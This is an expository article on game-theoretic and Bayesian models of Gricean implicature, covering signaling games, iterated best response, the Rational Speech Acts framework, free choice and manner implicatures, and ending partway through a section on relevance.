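# Game-theoretic models of conversation and implicature

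## What is an implicature, and how can a conversation be a game?

An implicature is something a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words and could in principle cancel or deny. Implicatures are a central subject of pragmatics, the part of linguistics and philosophy that studies how language is used in context. Over the past few decades, some linguists, philosophers and economists have modeled implicatures with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. In their models, a speaker chooses an utterance for its effect on a hearer, and the hearer, knowing this, asks why the speaker chose that utterance over others.

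In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice gave an example that is still used. A driver standing by a car that plainly won't move tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." Taken literally, the answer only gives the garage's location. But the driver reasonably sets off expecting to buy petrol there, because the passer-by would have had no reason to mention a garage they thought was closed or out of petrol.

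Grice separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the sentence, from what the speaker implicates. One can be true when the other is false. If the garage went out of business last week, the passer-by has still said something true, but the implicature that the driver can buy petrol there is false. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting what they said. If the passer-by had added "but I think it closes on Sundays", the driver would no longer expect to get petrol, but the statement that there is a garage would stand. Adding "but there is no garage" would contradict that statement. Circumstances can also cancel an implicature, for instance when the speaker is obviously not trying to help.

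### Grice's maxims

Grice started from the observation that conversation is usually a joint effort. The participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction, and expect one another to contribute what it requires at each point. He called this expectation the cooperative principle and placed four groups of more specific rules under it, the maxims of conversation.

The maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Grice compared it to mending a car together, where someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. The maxim of Quality is not to say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for. The maxim of Relation is "Be relevant", and the petrol exchange depends on it. The maxim of Manner is to speak briefly and in order, without obscurity or ambiguity. For example, if a reviewer writes that a singer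 "produced a series of sounds" closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home", instead of writing that the singer "sang" it, readers will conclude that the singing was dreadful.

As the reviewer's case shows, speakers often convey most when they appear to break a maxim. Grice imagined a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy post and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the student and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down. Irony works similarly through the maxim of Quality. When a speaker says "X is a fine friend" of a man who has just betrayed him, the speaker so obviously does not believe it that the audience looks for a related thought and finds the opposite one. Maxims can also conflict.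 If someone is asked where a friend lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France", the answer gives less than the questioner needs, probably because anything more precise would have been a guess, and so it conveys that the speaker does not know the town.

For Grice, a hearer had to be able to work out an implicature of this kind by argument, even if in practice the hearer grasps it at once. The hearer starts from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, and infers what the speaker must be thinking for the utterance to make sense. This reasoning does not always lead to a single answer. In Grice's example, a speaker reports that a friend is doing well at the bank and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker may mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous.

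Game theorists have worked hardest on a plainer case, the inference from "some" to "not all". *Signal to Act* (Franke, 2009) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the 1860s that a man told "I saw some of your children to-day" may infer that the speaker did not see them all. Mill argued that the hearer infers this because a speaker who had seen them all would most likely have said so, not because "some" means "not all". He added that the inference requires the speaker to have known whether all the children were there. Without this condition, the inference changes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, someone asked "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" replies "Some athletes smoke", which implies that the speaker doesn't know about the rest.

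Mill's argument depends on an utterance the speaker did not make. To interpret "some", the hearer has to consider what else the speaker could have said and when the speaker would have said it, and a speaker who chooses "some" has to anticipate this reasoning. Grice wanted to show that following the maxims is reasonable for anyone who cares about informing or influencing other people, but was unsure whether he could. Game theory defines precisely what "reasonable" means when two people's choices depend on each other. Franke uses it to bypass the maxims. In his view, linguists need to explain how people speak and interpret, and they can model this directly as rational behaviour, whether or not anyone can derive Grice's wording of the maxims from first principles.

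### The pieces of a signaling game

In a signaling game, an informed speaker sends a message and an uninformed hearer responds to it. Franke's simplest example concerns "some" and "all", and can be illustrated with an exam. A teacher has marked the papers, and a colleague wants to know how the class did. Both take for granted that somebody passed.

The game needs a set of speaker types. A type is the private fact the hearer is uncertain about, and here the two types are that only some of the students passed and that all of them did. The teacher knows which is true. The colleague has only prior probabilities, the degrees of confidence held before anyone speaks, which we set at one half for each type. The teacher can send one of two messages, "Some students passed" or "All students passed". Each has a literal meaning, which in the model is the set of types in which the sentence is true. "All"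 is true only if everyone passed, while "some" is true in both types, since if everyone passed, then some did.

After hearing a message, the colleague takes an action. This could be something practical, such as scheduling a resit, but in this example the colleague only has to settle on one of the two conclusions. Finally, utilities are numbers that represent how much each player likes an outcome. Teacher and colleague both get 1 if the colleague's conclusion is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and sending either message subtracts nothing from these utilities. Robert van Rooij and Michael Franke point out in *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) that modellers build in Grice's cooperative principle by giving both players the same utilities, and represent relevance by choosing which outcomes to reward.

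All this describes a situation and leaves open what anyone does in it. Behaviour enters with strategies. A speaker's strategy S assigns a message to every type, and a hearer's strategy R assigns an action to every message, including messages that never arrive. With two types, two messages and two actions there are four strategies on each side and so sixteen pairs. The value of a pair is its expected utility, the average payoff over the types, weighted by their prior probabilities P(t):

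EU(S, R) = Σ P(t) × U(t, S(t), R(S(t)))

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. For the hearer this involves a belief as well as a choice. On hearing message m, the colleague revises the prior by Bayes' rule, so that the probability of type t becomes

P(t | m) = P(t) × S(m | t) / Σ P(t′) × S(m | t′)

where S(m | t) is the probability that a speaker of type t sends m, and the sum runs over all types t′. The colleague then picks the action with the higher expected payoff.

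The idea comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how words could have conventional meanings without people having met to agree on them. He argued that a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, and that people stick to it because others do. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis called an equilibrium a "signaling system" if the speaker sends a different signal in each state of the world and the hearer responds correctly to every one.

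### Too many equilibria

The exam game has an equilibrium that matches ordinary usage. It also has others.

| Equilibrium | Teacher's message if only some passed | Teacher's message if all passed | Colleague's conclusion from "some" | Colleague's conclusion from "all" | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meaning | "some" | "all" | only some | all | 1 |
| Swapped meaning | "all" | "some" | all | only some | 1 |
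| Nothing conveyed | "some" | "some" | only some | only some | 1/2 |

In the first row, "some" conveys the implicature "not all". Neither player gains by changing strategy, since both already get the most the game offers. The same holds for the second row. If the colleague takes "all" to mean that only some passed, a teacher who reverts to normal English will be misunderstood. The third row is stable for a different reason. The teacher says "some" whatever happened, so the colleague learns nothing from the word and the colleague's probabilities stay at one half. Saying "all" would not help the teacher, because the colleague would draw the same conclusion from it. The colleague never hears "all" in this equilibrium, and so has no experience that would correct this interpretation.

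With even priors and free messages, six of the sixteen pairs are equilibria: the two informative ones and four in which the teacher always says the same thing. Franke shows that a weaker requirement, that both players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on, rules out none of the sixteen.

The philosopher Prashant Parikh has argued for selecting the equilibrium that is best for both players. This rules out the uninformative equilibria, but it can't decide between the usual and swapped meanings of "some" and "all", because both give a payoff of 1 and the two words are about equally easy to say. The method does better when one expression takes more effort to produce than another. "John killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing and "John caused the sheriff to die" an unusual one, although the two sentences have the same literal meaning in van Rooij and Franke's model.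 If nine killings in ten are ordinary and the longer sentence lowers the speaker's payoff by 0.1, the speaker averages 0.99 by using it only for unusual killings. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, but the speaker averages only 0.91.

Lewis could accept the swapped equilibrium because he was explaining where meaning comes from, and part of his explanation is that words could have had other meanings. According to the foreword to *Convention*, "big" could have meant "small". Chatain's *Gricean Equilibria in a General Signaling Game* contrasts Lewis's model, whose signals have no meaning in advance, with models of implicature, which usually constrain speakers by the meanings that words already have. The colleague in the exam game speaks English and knows that "some" is compatible with "all". A model of implicature has to explain how the colleague comes to hear "some" as "not all".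 Equilibrium alone cannot explain this because its definition doesn't refer to what words mean, so the model must also include literal meaning.

The obvious course is to write it into the rules, so that the teacher can only send true messages. The teacher then can't say "all" when only some students passed, which eliminates three of the six equilibria, including the swapped one. Two of the three that remain are uninformative. The one in the table requires the colleague to hear "all" and still conclude that only some passed. That is absurd if "all" is guaranteed to be true, and a stricter definition of equilibrium excludes it. The other is harder to rule out. In it, the teacher always says "some" and the colleague always concludes that everyone passed. A teacher whose students all passed has no reason to say anything different, and a teacher whose students did not all pass has no other true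 message to send. This equilibrium holds as long as a full pass is at least as likely as a partial one.

Fining the speaker for false messages has the same result. The fine has to exceed 1, the whole value of being understood by the colleague, or a teacher in the swapped equilibrium will pay it. Even a fine that large doesn't eliminate the stubborn case.

The alternative is to leave the game's rules unchanged and use literal meaning as the starting point for the players' reasoning about each other, as iterated best response models and the Rational Speech Acts framework do. Franke defends this approach partly by appealing to common sense, since people can say false things, and partly by considering what happens when speaker and hearer want different things.

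### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

The players' interests coincide in the exam game and in another of Franke's examples, where Alice is cooking either beef or fish and tells Bob which, so that he can bring the right wine. Grice mainly had cases like these in mind, but he did not think that cooperation in talk requires friendship. He noted that two people mending a car share an immediate aim, even if each intends to drive off in it and leave the other stranded.

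Games of pure opposition are at the far end. Suppose a judge flips a coin and only Alice sees how it lands. Bob wins if he guesses the result correctly, and Alice wins if he doesn't. Before he guesses, Alice may announce "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Bob would do well to ignore her announcement, which is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly affect who wins, it binds no one, and Bob cannot check it.

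In a variant of the game, the judge sometimes skips the coin flip and tells Alice that it is "cooperation time". If Bob guesses that this has happened, both win. If he mistakes cooperation time for a coin flip, or the reverse, both lose, so their interests are now partly shared. Alice can still announce whatever she likes, and the game again has a sensible equilibrium alongside odd ones in which, say, "heads" serves to announce cooperation. Franke expects first-time players to find the sensible one easily, with Bob believing "it's cooperation time" but taking "heads" or "tails" to show only that there was a coin flip. Yet all three announcements have clear literal meanings, and the rules treat them alike. A rule that forced Alice to tell the truth would make Bob's distrust of "heads" irrational, and a game without literal meaning would give him no reason to trust "cooperation time". Franke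 concludes that players must work out how literally to take words from each other's preferences, and that the modeller should not decide this for them.

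## How does a hearer get from "some" to "not all"?

Mill proposed that the hearer considers what else the speaker would have said. Two families of models turn this into a calculation that starts from the literal meanings of the words. In iterated best response (IBR), speaker and hearer take turns working out the best reply to each other's last strategy. The Rational Speech Acts framework (RSA) has the same back-and-forth, but its speakers only tend to choose better utterances, and its hearers end up with probabilities instead of a single conclusion.

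### Iterated best response

Suppose the colleague in the exam game takes words at face value. On hearing "all", they conclude that everyone passed. "Some" is true whether everyone passed or only some did, so on hearing it they are equally likely to conclude either.

A teacher who expects this says "all" if everyone passed, because "all" is sure to earn 1 and "some" earns 1/2 on average. If only some passed, the teacher says "some", because it still earns 1/2 on average and "all" earns nothing. A colleague who has followed this reasoning knows that the teacher says "some" only when not all the students passed, and so concludes that only some did. The teacher has no reason to reply differently to this colleague, so another round changes nothing. This fixed point is the equilibrium with the usual meaning.

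The swapped and uninformative equilibria still exist, but reasoning that starts from literal meaning doesn't lead to them here. The model also doesn't need a rule against false messages. The teacher could say "all" when only some passed, but gains nothing by lying to a hearer who shares their interests.

The exam game leaves out a sentence the teacher could have used, "Some but not all students passed." *Pragmatic Rationalizability* (Jäger and Ebert, 2009) includes such a sentence and also gives the hearer a safe option. In its example, Sally knows whether all or only some of the girls came to a party, and Robin has to act on what she tells him. The right action is worth 10 to both of them, the wrong one 0, and the safe one 9 in either case. Saying "some but not all" lowers Sally's payoff by 2 because it is longer. If Robin takes "some" literally, he chooses the safe action, since a guess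 would be worth only 5 on average. So if only some of the girls came, Sally gets 9 from "some" and 8 from "some but not all", and she says "some". If they all came, she says "all" and gets 10. Once Robin works this out, he takes "some" to mean "not all" and acts on that, so Sally now gets 10 for saying "some".

This depends on the safe action being nearly as good as the right one. If the safe action is worth only 6, Sally does better to use the longer sentence, and she never says "some". Jäger and Ebert then make each player unsure which of the two sets of payoffs applies to the other. At first Sally says "some" when the safe action is nearly as good as the right one and "some but not all" when it is much worse. Robin learns from either phrase that not all the girls came. Sally can then use the shorter phrase in both cases, and "some" conveys "not all" even with payoffs that would not have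 produced the implicature by themselves.

The replies don't always converge. If Sally's host wants to serve her the curry she dislikes, each round of replies reverses the one before, and her words convey no information.

### Free choice

"You may take an apple or a pear" normally lets a guest take whichever they prefer. Linguists call this a free choice reading. In standard logic the sentence means only that at least one of the two is allowed. The reasoning we used for "some" doesn't produce the free choice reading. The host could have said "You may take an apple" or "You may take a pear", and either would have been more informative. If the guest infers that both are false, neither fruit is allowed, which contradicts what the host said.

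The linguists Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama proposed a solution in 2002. "You may take an apple" usually suggests "but not a pear", and "You may take a pear" suggests the reverse. A host who instead says "You may take an apple or a pear" may be avoiding both suggestions, in which case the guest can have either fruit. To work this out, the guest must compare the host's sentence with what the alternatives would have conveyed, not just with their literal meanings. Franke's *Free Choice from Iterated Best Response* shows that further rounds of best replies can produce this comparison without any special rule.

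His game has three equally likely speaker types, under which the guest may take only an apple, only a pear, or either. Both players earn 1 if the guest identifies the speaker's type.

| Sentence | Literal hearer | Hearer's first reply | Hearer's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may take an apple" | only an apple, or either | only an apple | only an apple |
| "You may take a pear" | only a pear, or either | only a pear | only a pear |
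| "You may take an apple or a pear" | any of the three | any of the three | either |

A literal hearer who is told "You may take an apple" has two possibilities left and so guesses correctly half the time. After "an apple or a pear", three possibilities are left, and the hearer guesses correctly a third of the time. The host therefore avoids the longer sentence. The host says "apple" if only apples are on offer, "pear" if only pears are, and either one if both are, since the two short sentences then work equally well.

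A guest who anticipates this and hears "apple" will think that only apples are on offer. A host with only apples always says "apple", and a host with both fruits says it half the time, so the odds are two to one that the host has only apples. The guest doesn't expect to hear "an apple or a pear". Franke assumes that a hearer who receives an unexpected message still believes it is true and otherwise keeps the prior probabilities, so the guest guesses among the three types.

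If the guest may take either fruit, the host now does best to say "an apple or a pear", because both short sentences are certain to be misunderstood and the longer one still has a one in three chance of being understood. No other type of host says it, so in the next round the guest concludes from it that either fruit is fine. This is again a fixed point. The game also has an equilibrium in which the host says "an apple or a pear" whatever the guest is allowed to take, and the guest concludes "either" from every sentence. As in the exam game, requiring an equilibrium doesn't rule this one out.

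The derivation is sensitive to the guest's prior beliefs. If the guest thinks it even very slightly more likely that only apples are on offer than either of the other possibilities, the guest will take the surprise message to mean "only an apple", and the free choice reading never appears, however many rounds follow. Franke justifies equal priors by saying that the game represents a generic context, in which the hearer has no particular expectations. Fox and Katzir (2020), in *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures*, reply that the calculation must then ignore what people actually believe, which is awkward for a theory that treats implicature as ordinary reasoning about a speaker.

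In *RSA vs IBR*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also questions a version that starts from a speaker who picks true sentences at random. At one stage of the reasoning in that version, a host with both fruits on offer expects every sentence to be misunderstood, and so picks one at random. Schwarz objects that such a host would prefer a short sentence, or say nothing. The preference for short sentences is less of a problem when the reasoning starts with the hearer, as above, because the longer sentence then has a one in three chance of being understood. The host would still have reason to use it as long as the effort of saying it is worth less than a third of the value of being understood.

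A third option causes more trouble. Anyone told "You are allowed to eat the cake, the ice cream, or the fruit" can normally choose among the three. Franke sketched an extension to any number of options, but said it needed a more careful set-up and later noted that his model did not generalise in this way. Fox and Katzir show why with a simplified version. If only one dessert is allowed, four of the seven possible sentences are true, and if two are allowed, six are true. This difference lets "You may eat the cake" convey "only the cake". But once the three single-dessert sentences have their meanings, the other four sentences are true in every remaining situation, so the hearer can't use them to tell those situations apart. The same problem arises when someone asks which of the three desserts are allowed and hears "the cake or the ice cream", which should convey that both are allowed and the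 fruit is not.

Fox and Katzir prefer a grammatical theory, in which the sentence contains a silent word similar to "only". In the variant they use, this word first denies any alternatives that can all be denied without an arbitrary choice among them, then affirms the others if they can all be true together. With three desserts, it can't deny any of the alternatives without such a choice, so it affirms them all, and the number of options makes no difference. The theory also allows for implicatures inside larger sentences, which are harder to explain as conclusions about why someone spoke. *Iterated Rationality Models and Conjunctive Readings of Disjunctions* (Frischoff, 2025) describes linguists as still divided between the two approaches.

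### Rational Speech Acts

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced RSA in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its basic form in three equations. They begin with a literal hearer, H₀, who believes whatever the message literally means:

H₀(t | m) ∝ P(t) × ⟦m⟧(t)

Here ⟦m⟧(t) is 1 if message m is true in type t and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled until the probabilities sum to 1. The speaker S₁ chooses among messages by considering how H₀ would take them:

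S₁(m | t) ∝ exp(α × [log H₀(t | m) − C(m)])

A message is useful if it makes the literal hearer confident of the truth, and less useful if its cost, C(m), is high. The rationality parameter α determines how strongly the speaker favours the better messages. As α grows, the speaker comes closer to always choosing the best one, as in IBR. Finally, the pragmatic hearer H₁ uses Bayes' rule to work back from the message to the type:

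H₁(t | m) ∝ P(t) × S₁(m | t)

In the exam game, with equal priors and no costs, a literal colleague who hears "some" gives each type a probability of 1/2, while one who hears "all" is certain that all the students passed. With α at 1, a teacher whose students all passed gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, and so says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If only some passed, the teacher always says "some". A pragmatic colleague who hears "some" therefore believes that only some passed with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. With α at 4, the weight of "some" when all passed falls to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16.

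| | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the teacher says "some" when all passed | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Literal hearer's belief in "only some" after "some" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pragmatic hearer's belief in "only some" after "some" | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Most RSA models stop at H₁. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, continue the reasoning with a second speaker who addresses H₁, a second hearer who interprets that speaker, and so on. With α at 1, the hearer's belief in "only some" rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and then 0.88. It approaches certainty but never reaches it, because there is always a chance that the speaker says "some" when "all" is true.

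If the teacher can also say "some but not all" without penalty, the teacher is as likely to say "some" when all passed as when only some did, and the implicature disappears. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Many theories avoid it by restricting which alternatives count. Bergen and colleagues instead penalize the longer phrase, so that speakers use it less. With α at 1, a penalty of 1 brings belief in "only some" to 0.63, and a penalty of 2 to 0.70.

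The result also depends on the hearer's prior beliefs. If the colleague was 90% sure beforehand that everyone had passed, hearing "some" lowers this only to 81% when α is 1. The colleague has shifted towards "not all" but still thinks that everyone probably passed. Scontras and colleagues therefore measure what an utterance conveys by how far the hearer's beliefs end up from those that its literal meaning alone would have produced.

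The speaker equation can also be read in terms of Grice's maxims. With equal priors, it multiplies three factors. The first depends on whether the message is true (Quality), the second is larger when the message is true in fewer types (Quantity), and the third falls as the message's cost rises (Manner). The parameter α affects only Quantity and Manner. However low α is, the speaker never chooses a false message, because it would leave the literal hearer with zero belief in the truth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

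The model needs an addition to explain exaggeration, because its basic speaker can never say anything false. Someone who complains of paying "a million dollars" for a coffee does exactly that. Researchers have addressed this by letting the speaker care about only part of what the hearer concludes. If the speaker only wants to convey annoyance, an absurd price does this well. The hearer knows that coffee never costs a million dollars, and infers that the price was high and the speaker was annoyed by it.

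### When the speaker may not know

RSA can also represent Mill's condition that the speaker must know the full facts. A speaker who is unsure what is true averages the usefulness of each message over everything that might be true. A teacher who hasn't seen every result therefore says "some", because "all" would be infinitely bad if it were false.

The colleague now has two explanations for "some". Either the teacher knows that not everyone passed, or the teacher doesn't know. Let k be the probability that the teacher has seen the results. With α at 1, the colleague's belief in "only some" is

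H₁(only some | "some") = 1 / (2 − 2k/3)

If the teacher certainly knows, this gives the colleague a probability of 0.75 for "not all", as before. If there is an even chance that the teacher knows, the probability is 0.6, and if the teacher certainly doesn't know, hearing "some" leaves it at 0.5. Doubt about what the teacher knows still matters when α is higher. At α = 4, an even chance that the teacher knows lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.65.

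Researchers have found a similar pattern in experiments, but Fox and Katzir argue that it isn't evidence for one theory over another. In the grammatical theory, the hearer still has to judge whether "all" is a relevant alternative and whether the sentence contains the silent "only", and what the speaker probably knows can affect both judgments.

### Why odd phrasing suggests odd circumstances

"John caused the sheriff to die" suggests an unusual killing. Linguists call this a manner implicature, after Grice's maxim of manner. The implicature follows if speaker and hearer choose the most efficient equilibrium, but Bergen and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how they would find that equilibrium in a single conversation.

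IBR can explain it with a surprise message. Jäger and Ebert compare "John stopped the car" with "John made the car stop". In their example, John braked normally three times in four and otherwise did something odd, such as driving into a wall. Being understood earns the speaker 5 points, and using the longer sentence loses 1. A literal hearer takes either sentence to mean that John braked, so the speaker never uses the longer one. If the hearer hears it anyway, the hearer concludes that they have overlooked something and treats any interpretation that makes the sentence true as possible. A speaker reporting an odd event now has a reason to use the longer sentence, because it might be understood and the short one certainly won't be. A speaker reporting ordinary braking has no reason to take that risk. In the next round, the hearer therefore takes the longer sentence to mean that something odd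 happened.

Here the hearer must be willing to abandon the prior belief that John probably braked. Under the rule Franke used for free choice, the hearer would keep that belief, and the longer sentence would never acquire its special meaning.

Bergen and colleagues prove that basic RSA can't produce the effect. If two messages have the same literal meaning, the literal hearer treats them identically, so the speaker prefers the shorter one by the same factor for every type. The pragmatic hearer learns nothing about the type from the longer one, because that factor cancels out in Bayes' rule. The same argument applies to every later round. Surprise messages can't produce the effect either, because an RSA speaker uses every true message with some probability.

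Free choice poses a related difficulty. In the basic equations with α at 1, the probability that the guest may take either fruit falls from 0.33 to 0.24 after the host says "an apple or a pear", because a host offering both had two better sentences available.

For manner implicatures, Bergen and colleagues propose that the hearer is unsure exactly what the speaker takes the words to mean. They call this lexical uncertainty. A lexicon L assigns a literal meaning to each sentence, and each speaker uses one lexicon. The pragmatic hearer doesn't know which, and so averages over them:

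S₁(m | t, L) ∝ exp(α × [log H₀(t | m, L) − C(m)])

H₁(t | m) ∝ P(t) × Σ P(L) × S₁(m | t, L)

The sum runs over all the lexicons. Each lexicon may make a sentence's meaning more specific but can't make it contradictory. In the sheriff example, "killed" and "caused to die" could each mean any killing, only an ordinary one, or only an unusual one, which gives nine lexicons. The model assigns them equal probability. It also includes a message that is always true but carries a large penalty in the speaker's utility, so that the speaker always has something true to say.

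Suppose that nine killings in ten are ordinary, α is 4, the longer sentence has a cost of 0.5, and "killed" means any killing to the speaker. A literal hearer of "killed" is already 90% sure that the killing was ordinary, so a speaker reporting an ordinary killing has little need of the longer sentence. Even if it means precisely "an ordinary killing", the speaker uses it only 17% of the time. A speaker reporting an unusual killing has more need of it, because a literal hearer of "killed" would give an unusual killing only a 10% chance. If the longer sentence means "an unusual killing", this speaker uses it more than 99% of the time.

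The difference is small when averaged over all nine lexicons. On hearing "caused to die", the pragmatic hearer's belief in an unusual killing rises from 0.10 to 0.13. But the next speaker can exploit the difference, and further rounds raise that belief to 0.29, 0.70 and 0.99. These rounds enlarge the difference only because α is greater than 1. With α at 1, the initial difference would remain but not grow.

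The change weakens the original implicature only slightly. In the exam game with α at 1, the hearer's belief in "only some" after "some" falls from 0.75 to 0.71. Franke and Jäger had suggested a different repair in 2013, in which speakers with no good option experiment more. Bergen and colleagues thought this reasonable but knew of no tests of it.

### What the models assume about rationality

Both models assume less of people than equilibrium does. Each player only has to respond to someone who reasons one step less, down to someone who takes words literally. Within each step, IBR assumes more than RSA, because its players always choose the best reply, however small the advantage, and its hearer must commit to one interpretation. In RSA, speakers can make mistakes and hearers only update their beliefs.

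Schwarz thinks the iterated best response (IBR) model is wrong about hearers. If a speaker chooses at random among true sentences, a hearer of "some" should be two-thirds confident that not all the students passed. It would be odd for this hearer to "choose" the reading "not all", since people who are two-thirds sure of something don't act as if it were certain. Jäger and Ebert's Robin, for example, would still take the safe action at those odds.

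The objection doesn't affect the derivation of "not all" given above. That derivation starts with a literal hearer. A speaker addressing that hearer says "some" only if not everyone passed, so the next hearer can be certain of "not all". It is a stronger objection to the derivation of free choice, where the guest who hears "You may take an apple" is only two-thirds sure that pears are excluded, yet the next step treats this as certain. Schwarz shows that RSA-style hearers, who only assign probabilities, can reach the same result after more rounds. His version still needs speakers who always choose the best message. If they sometimes make mistakes, "an apple or a pear" is no longer surprising and the derivation fails.

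RSA is more realistic because it allows for mistakes, but this also removes the surprises that IBR relies on. RSA therefore needs another way to derive manner implicatures. Lexical uncertainty can supply them, but it is an additional assumption about language and doesn't follow from rational choice. RSA also has a parameter, α, that researchers have to estimate from data. Experiments are needed to determine how well the resulting predictions fit people and how many rounds of reasoning people actually go through.

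### Do the maxims follow from cooperation and rationality?

IBR and RSA don't quite show that the maxims follow from rational cooperation, as Grice hoped, because they assume that reasoning starts from literal meaning. Chatain drops that assumption and lets speakers send any signal they like, as in Lewis's games. He then asks whether there is an equilibrium in which speakers obey Quality and Quantity, given what the English words mean. He defines obeying Quality as saying only what you are certain is true, and obeying Quantity as not choosing a message when a strictly stronger one would also satisfy Quality.

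With two types, the usual equilibrium of the exam game qualifies, but it fits equally well with a language in which "some" literally means "only some". English differs from that language in that its speakers also say "some" when they don't know about the rest.

Chatain therefore adds speakers with every degree of confidence that "all" is true, from 0 to 1. The hearer must guess how confident the speaker is, and both players do better the closer the guess. A speaker who obeys the maxims says "all" only if completely certain. A hearer who expects this guesses 1 on hearing "all" and something lower on hearing "some". But a speaker who is 99% sure would rather have the hearer guess 1 than a much lower figure, and so says "all". If a slightly wrong guess is only slightly worse than a perfect one, speakers can obey the maxims in equilibrium only if none of them is almost, but not completely, certain.

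One of Chatain's examples shows how large the effect can be. The speaker knows that "all" is true a quarter of the time and knows that it is false another quarter. The other half of the time, the speaker's confidence that "all" is true is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The hearer guesses this confidence, and the loss from a wrong guess grows with the square of the error. A hearer who expects the speaker to follow the maxims will respond to "some" by guessing 1/3. A speaker who is more than two-thirds confident then does better to say "all". If speaker and hearer keep adjusting to each other, they can settle on an equilibrium in which saying "all" means only that the speaker thinks "all" is more likely true than false.

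RSA's way of scoring beliefs avoids this problem by imposing an infinite loss when the hearer rules out something the speaker considers possible, so even a speaker who is 99% sure won't say "all". But Chatain shows that a speaker can still do better with a weaker statement, against the maxim of Quantity. In his example, someone asks what is in a cupboard that contains coffee, tea or both. Nine times in ten the speaker knows exactly what is there, so a hearer who is told "coffee" thinks there is only about a 5% chance of tea as well. If the speaker is certain of the coffee but thinks there is an even chance of tea, "coffee" is too misleading and has a payoff of about −0.88. "Coffee or tea" has a payoff of about −0.41, because it leaves the hearer thinking that tea is quite possible.

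A defender of Grice can try to relax Quality, so that speakers need only be confident enough in what they say. Chatain leaves open whether this would work, but points to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson that high confidence isn't enough to assert something. If your ticket is one of a hundred in a lottery and I haven't seen the result, I shouldn't tell you "Your ticket did not win", even though I can be 99% sure that it didn't. A defender can also question the game itself, since hearers usually want to know about the cupboard, not the exact state of the speaker's mind.

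Chatain also considers the response that conversation follows the maxims but isn't in equilibrium. This could happen if the speaker replies to a literal hearer, as in the first round of IBR and RSA. In the cupboard example, the speaker then follows Quantity. A literal hearer who is told "coffee" has no reason to think that tea is unlikely, and gives it a probability of about one half, almost exactly what the speaker believes. The speaker who is certain of the coffee therefore does best to say "coffee", as Grice would expect.

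Quality is harder to defend in this way. If the loss grows with the square of the error, a speaker who is more than 75% confident says "all" even to a literal hearer. Starting from literal meaning doesn't prevent this. RSA prevents it by making the penalty for ruling out the truth infinite. The defender would need to explain why cooperative people should treat even a small risk of doing so as infinitely bad.

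## How does a hearer find the unstated link between two remarks?

Some implicatures require the hearer to work out how one remark bears on another. On hearing "Max fell. John pushed him", most people conclude that the push caused the fall, though neither sentence mentions a cause. Grice's stranded driver, told "There is a garage round the corner", concludes that the garage has petrol. These inferences, like many implicatures, don't involve comparing a word with a stronger one, as a hearer does when taking "some" to mean "not all".

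Reasoning about stronger alternatives gives the wrong result for the driver. Suppose the passer-by says the most relevant thing they know, and the driver infers that anything more relevant is false. "There is a garage round the corner, and it's open" would have been more relevant than what the passer-by said, so the driver would conclude that the garage is closed.

The linguist Anton Benz, in *On Relevance Scale Approaches*, shows that no other way of ranking remarks by relevance solves the problem. In his counterexample, a shopping centre in Berlin has two supermarkets that sell Argentine wine, a Kaiser's and an Edeka. A customer asks where to buy some, and an assistant replies that there is a Kaiser's in the basement. The customer should infer that Kaiser's sells Argentine wine, and nothing about Edeka. But mentioning either shop would have been equally helpful, so the two answers have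 the same rank. If mentioning Edeka implies that Edeka sells the wine, this must be because "Edeka doesn't sell it" ranks higher and the assistant didn't say it. That statement would then also rank higher than the answer about Kaiser's, so mentioning Kaiser's would imply that Edeka sells the wine, which the customer should not infer.

Benz concludes that, besides measuring how valuable information is to the hearer, the model has to represent the speaker, who knows more than the hearer and can predict what the hearer will do with each answer.

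### Answers that lead to the best choice

Benz and van Rooij, in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*, start from the choice the hearer faces and work backwards. They give the driver these payoffs:

| | Garage has petrol | Garage has no petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Go round the corner | 10 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the driver thinks that a garage is as likely as not to have petrol. If the driver takes the remark literally, going is worth 4.5 on average and doing nothing is worth 0, so the driver goes. The passer-by can predict this. If the garage has no petrol, the trip is worth -1 to the driver, and a passer-by who wants what the driver wants would keep quiet or add that the garage is closed. The passer-by therefore mentions the garage only if it has petrol. A driver who follows this reasoning becomes certain that it does.

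The model also explains why some answers don't imply "and nowhere else". A tourist in Amsterdam asks where to buy Italian wine, and a local says "At the central station." The tourist needs only one shop, so the local had no reason to mention a second, and the tourist can't conclude anything about other shops from the local's silence. The same reasoning gives the right result in Berlin, where the answer is good only if Kaiser's sells the wine, whether or not Edeka does.

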